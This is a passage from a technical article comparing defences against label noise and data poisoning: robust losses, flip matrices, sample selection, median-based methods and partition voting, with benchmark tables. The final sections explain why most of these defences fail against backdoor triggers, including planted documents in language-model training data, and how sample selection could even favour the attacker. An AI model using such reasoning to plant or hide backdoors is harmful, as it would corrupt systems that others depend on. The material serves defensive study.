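where q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is half the absolute error. In the earlier example of a cat labelled "dog", the network gave the label a probability of 0.1% and cross-entropy gave a loss of 6.9. With q = 0.7, the loss is 1.4. The pull on the network's raw score for "dog" falls further, from 0.999 to about 0.008, because this loss multiplies it by p^q.

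The drawback is that an untrained network also gives correct labels a low probability. With 100 classes, each label starts at about 1%, so at q = 1 the correct labels contribute only a hundredth of the gradient they would under cross-entropy. This helps explain why absolute error is hard to train with, a problem that Hu and Ma (2026) note in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*.

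Absolute error has a useful property that cross-entropy lacks. For any output of the network, its losses for all c possible labels add up to the same constant, C. Losses with this property are called symmetric. Suppose the true class has loss L and uniform noise changes a share ε of the labels. The average loss over the noisy labels is then

(1 − ε) · L + ε/(c − 1) · (C − L) = (1 − εc/(c − 1)) · L + a constant

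As long as ε is below (c − 1)/c, the factor in front of L is positive, so the output that is best for the clean labels is also best for the noisy ones. The earlier calculation for cross-entropy had the same limit, but there the noise made the best output less confident.

The cancellation depends on the wrong labels being spread evenly. Generalised cross-entropy is exactly symmetric only when q is 1, but its results show the same dependence. Hu and Ma trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10. With 40% uniform flips, generalised cross-entropy reached 82.3% accuracy and ordinary cross-entropy 58.1%. When the flips followed a fixed pattern from class to class, also at a rate of 40%, generalised cross-entropy gave no benefit, reaching 72.8% against 73.6% for ordinary cross-entropy.

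Newer losses, called asymmetric losses, make the weaker assumption that the right label is more common than any single wrong one. Hu and Ma built one that also compares the recorded class with every other class in pairs, and it reached 80.7% on the patterned flips. Limited data remains a problem for robust losses. In their tests on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of generalised cross-entropy rose quickly, then stalled or fell under several kinds of noise as the network began to memorise wrong labels.

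### Correcting for known flip rates

If a developer knows how often people mistake each class for each other class, they can put these rates in a matrix and multiply the network's probabilities by it during training. The result is a prediction of the recorded label, which may be wrong. The loss compares this prediction with the recorded label, so the network's own output remains a prediction of the true class.

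For example, suppose annotators label 30% of cats "dog" and 10% of dogs "cat". If the network gives "cat" a probability p, the probability of the label "cat" is

0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.6p

If a certain kind of blurry picture shows a cat 60% of the time, then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 46% of such pictures have the label "cat". An ordinary network would learn a 46% probability of "cat" and answer "dog". The corrected network matches the labels when 0.1 + 0.6p = 0.46, so it learns p = 0.6 and correctly answers "cat".

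A wrong matrix can undo this. If the developer assumes annotators mislabel only 10% of cats, solving 0.1 + 0.8p = 0.46 gives p = 0.45, and the network answers "dog". Overestimating the rate causes the opposite mistake. Pictures that show a cat 40% of the time are labeled "cat" 34% of the time. If the developer assumes annotators mislabel 45% of cats, solving 0.1 + 0.45p = 0.34 gives p ≈ 0.53, and the network answers "cat".

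The correction also magnifies chance errors in the labels. With two classes and flip rates r₁ and r₂, it multiplies these errors by 1/(1 − r₁ − r₂), which is 1.7 in the example but 10 if both rates are 45%. With 100 classes, the matrix has 9,900 separate flip rates, and CIFAR-100N has only about five training labels per flip rate. Hu and Ma note that such methods depend heavily on an accurate estimate of the noise.

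Even a matrix with the correct average flip rates fails if mistakes depend on the individual image. In the earlier example, where people mislabel every truck photographed from the front, the matrix has a 20% flip rate for trucks, but a network trained with the correction still learns to label all front views of trucks as automobiles.

The measured benefit is uncertain. A table in *NCSAM Noise-Compensated Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Noisy Label Learning* (2026) lists 83.3% accuracy for this method on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform flips, against 82.7% for cross-entropy and 89.3% for generalised cross-entropy. Those baselines come from earlier papers. The same table has a second entry for ordinary training at 70.3%, so the method's advantage depends on the baseline.

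### Keeping the samples with a low loss

Sample selection assumes that mislabeled examples tend to have a high loss early in training, as described earlier. Small-loss selection ranks the examples in each batch by loss and trains only on those with the lowest loss, typically a fraction of about 1 − ε of the batch.

A network that selects its own examples can reinforce its own mistakes. Once it has memorised a wrong label, that label has a low loss, so the network keeps training on it. In co-teaching, two networks with different random starting values each select examples for the other. A wrong label that one network has memorised may still have a high loss for the other.

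Hard examples with correct labels can also have a high loss. Suppose a batch of 100 images has 72 easy images with correct labels, 8 hard ones with correct labels, and 20 with wrong labels. Ten of the wrong labels are obvious mistakes, and the other ten are plausible ones to which the network already gives substantial probability. If the plausible mistakes have a lower loss than the hard images, a method that keeps the 80 images with the lowest loss will select the 72 easy images and 8 plausible mistakes. It excludes all the hard images, and a tenth of the labels it selects are wrong. The network then gets no training on the hard images, so their loss may stay high and the method may keep excluding them. People tend to make plausible mistakes, so this problem is likely to be worse with human labels than with synthetic flips.

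Confident learning looks for wrong labels using a model's predictions on examples it was not trained on. For each class, it sets a threshold equal to the average probability the model gives that class on examples with that label. If the threshold for "dog" is 80%, a picture labelled "cat" counts as a probable dog when the model gives "dog" 85%, but not 60%. Separate thresholds allow for classes to which the model tends to give lower probabilities. The method also estimates the flip matrix by counting the suspected mistakes for each pair of classes.

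Consistent mistakes are harder to find because the model can learn them as a pattern. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels. One version of confident learning missed 1.6% of the wrong labels when the flips were uniform, but 31% when all the wrong labels for a class went to one other class. Another detector, adjusted to the same operating point, missed only 1.7% in the second case, so not all detectors have this weakness.

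Later methods keep the suspicious images and ignore only their labels. DivideMix, for example, treats these images as unlabelled and has its networks predict their labels. This uses hard images that small-loss selection would discard, although the predicted labels may also be wrong. *Leveraging Dissimilarity Invariance as a Robust Anchor for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Fan and Li, 2026) lists published accuracies of 92.9% for DivideMix and 21.1% for co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with 80% uniform noise.

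Fan and Li found that label noise changed how similar a network's internal representations of related classes were, but had little effect on unrelated classes, such as frogs and automobiles. On average, the similarity score changed by 0.12 for related classes and 0.03 for unrelated ones. Their own addition, NegScale, uses the more stable relationships to limit false similarities between the rest.

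### Scores on human labelling mistakes

Hu and Ma tested many losses on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, the image sets that people had relabelled. Within each set, they used the same network for every loss. The percentages in the column headings are the shares of wrong labels.

| Loss | Aggregate (9%) | Random 1 (17%) | Worst (40%) | CIFAR-100N (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.1% | 78.8% | 61.8% | 49.7% |
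| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.3% | 85.5% | 75.3% | 51.6% |
| Joint asymmetric loss | 90.0% | 88.9% | 81.2% | 59.3% |
| Hu and Ma's quadratic version | 89.8% | 88.9% | 81.8% | 59.8% |

On CIFAR-100N, generalised cross-entropy improved accuracy by only 1.9 points over cross-entropy. With 40% uniform label flips on the same images, it improved accuracy by 17.5 points, from 40.0% to 57.5%. Much of its success on synthetic noise therefore came from the errors being spread evenly across classes.

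Fan and Li's comparison covers methods that select or relabel samples:

| Method | Aggregate (9%) | Random 1 (17%) | Worst (40%) | CIFAR-100N (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching | 89.9% | 87.8% | 62.3% | 40.5% |
| DivideMix | 93.2% | 92.8% | 89.2% | 55.2% |
| RoLR, another method that replaces labels | 95.4% | 94.9% | 92.3% | 62.3% |
| RoLR with NegScale | 96.6% | 96.2% | 93.5% | 66.3% |

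The two tables can't be merged. In a separate test, Fan and Li trained an ordinary network with cross-entropy on the Worst labels and got 83.3%, while Hu and Ma got 61.8% and Wei and colleagues got 77.7%. These gaps come from different networks and training recipes, and they are as large as most of the gaps between methods. The second table also combines results from an earlier paper with Fan and Li's own runs. This may be why co-teaching scores 21 points below ordinary training on the Worst labels, so the low score is only weak evidence that co-teaching does harm.

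Methods that reuse images without relying on their labels probably have an advantage on CIFAR-10N, since DivideMix beat Fan and Li's ordinary network by 6 points on the Worst labels. A direct comparison with the newer losses would need the same network and training recipe for both.

### Choosing among gradients

Robust gradient aggregation works on the updates to the network instead of the losses. The medoid method in *Robust stochastic first order methods in heavy-tailed noise* computes a gradient for each chunk of data and updates the network with the one that has the smallest total distance to the others.

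A short argument shows why one bad chunk can't lead it far astray. Suppose that four of five chunk gradients lie within a distance r of the true gradient, and that the fifth lies at a distance R. The fifth is at least R − r from each of the others, so its total distance is at least 4(R − r). Any good chunk is at most 2r from each of the other three good ones and R + r from the bad one, so its total is at most R + 7r. The method can choose the bad chunk only if

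4(R − r) ≤ R + 7r, or equivalently R ≤ 11r/3

The chosen gradient is therefore never more than about 3.7r from the true one, even if an adversary picked the fifth.

The paper's convergence proof relies on a stronger assumption, that the random errors in the gradients are symmetric, meaning that an error in one direction is as likely as the opposite error. The errors may have infinite variance, and five chunks are still enough to give the chosen gradient a finite variance. Trucks that are always mislabelled as automobiles break the symmetry assumption because their errors all push the same way. The proof doesn't need symmetry in some settings, for example if each step uses more samples than the last.

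On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the medoid method with three chunks reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for standard training, but took about twice as long. Its training loss was also much higher, which the paper attributes to ignoring the most extreme gradients. Another possible reason is that each step used only about 85 of the 256 images in a batch, and small, irregular steps can limit memorisation. Taking the median of each coordinate, which uses all the chunks, gave no improvement. As with DeepMoM, training on a randomly chosen chunk would help separate the two explanations. The paper did not test any of the methods on corrupted training data.

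### Generative networks with a median

A generative adversarial network consists of a generator, which produces artificial images, and a discriminator, which scores real and artificial images. The discriminator learns to maximize the difference between the average scores of the real and artificial images, while the generator learns to minimize it. If some of the real images are corrupted, the generator learns to imitate those too.

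*Distribution Estimation of Contaminated Data via DNN-based MoM-GANs* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the average score of the real images with a median-of-means. The artificial images don't need this protection, so their scores are still averaged. At each step, the discriminator trains on the median block of real images and the artificial ones.

They tested this on handwritten digits by adding images of random noise to half of the batches. At a noise level of 2%, each affected batch of 64 contained about one noise image. They scored the generated images by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares their features with those of real images and is lower for better imitations. The median version scored 18.6 and the ordinary version 76.5.

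The advantage was much smaller when handwritten digits were added to a collection of clothing images, with scores of 20.2 and 23.8 at the same noise level. At 13% the advantage was large again, with scores of 23.9 and 118.1, but the digits in that test were confined to 30% of the blocks, so most blocks were certain to be clean.

Their theory allows arbitrary outliers as long as most blocks are clean. However, part of the error bound shrinks only as n^(−b/p), where p is the number of pixels and b measures the smoothness of the functions used to compare the distributions. These images have 784 pixels, so with b = 1, halving that part would take 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, times as many images. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the method than the bound is.

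### Voting across separately trained models

Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) proposes a defence that gives a guarantee for each prediction. The defence divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part based only on the sample's content, so adding one sample can't change where the others are assigned.

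An added or deleted sample therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote. Suppose the winning class has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂. A changed vote takes at most one from the winner and gives at most one to the runner-up, so r changed votes reduce the lead by at most 2r. The prediction can't change as long as

2r < v₁ − v₂

For example, if 140 of 250 models vote "cat" and 60 vote "dog", the lead is 80, so adding any 39 samples would not change the result. Altering an existing sample counts as one deletion and one addition, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part.

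More parts allow for a larger lead but leave each model with less data. With 250 parts, each CIFAR-10 model is trained on only 200 images. Levine and Feizi could guarantee predictions for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added samples on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10.

For the attack with 250 planted documents, the lead would have to exceed 500 votes. That would take at least 501 models that all agree, each trained on about 0.5 billion of the largest model's 260 billion tokens. Language models also produce long texts instead of choosing from a few classes, so it is not obvious how they should vote.

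### Which methods need the noise to be random

| Method | What it relies on | Needs random noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric losses | Wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes | Yes |
| Asymmetric losses | The right label is the most common one for every kind of input | Partly |
| Flip matrix | Known flip rates that are the same for all images in a class | Yes |
| Sample selection | Wrong labels are harder to learn than right ones | Yes |
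| Medoid gradients | Errors are as likely in one direction as in the opposite one | Yes, for the convergence proof |
| Median-of-means generative networks | Most blocks are clean | No |
| Partition voting | The number of bad samples is small | No |

If every training image with a backdoor trigger has the attacker's label, the training set has no correctly labeled images with that trigger. Each of the classification losses above is then lowest on those images when the network predicts the attacker's label. A flip matrix would hardly help, because 250 planted images among 50,000 change the overall error rate by only half a percentage point.

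Sample selection could help the attacker. In the BackdoorBench experiments, classifiers learned planted samples faster than clean ones, so planted samples may have a low loss early in training. If they make up 1% of the data and selection discards a fifth of it but no planted samples, their share rises to 1.25%. Confident learning may also miss planted images, because the model that scores one has usually trained on others with the same trigger and so would give the attacker's label a high probability.

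A block method doesn't need corruption to be random, but an attacker can still defeat it by planting samples in most of the blocks or choosing samples whose scores and gradients look ordinary. Partition voting protects against both attacks, including for predictions on images with the trigger, but only up to the guaranteed number of samples. If careless annotators mislabel 5% of 50,000 images, they produce 2,500 bad samples, far more than the guarantees on CIFAR-10 cover, although a robust loss may handle such errors well.
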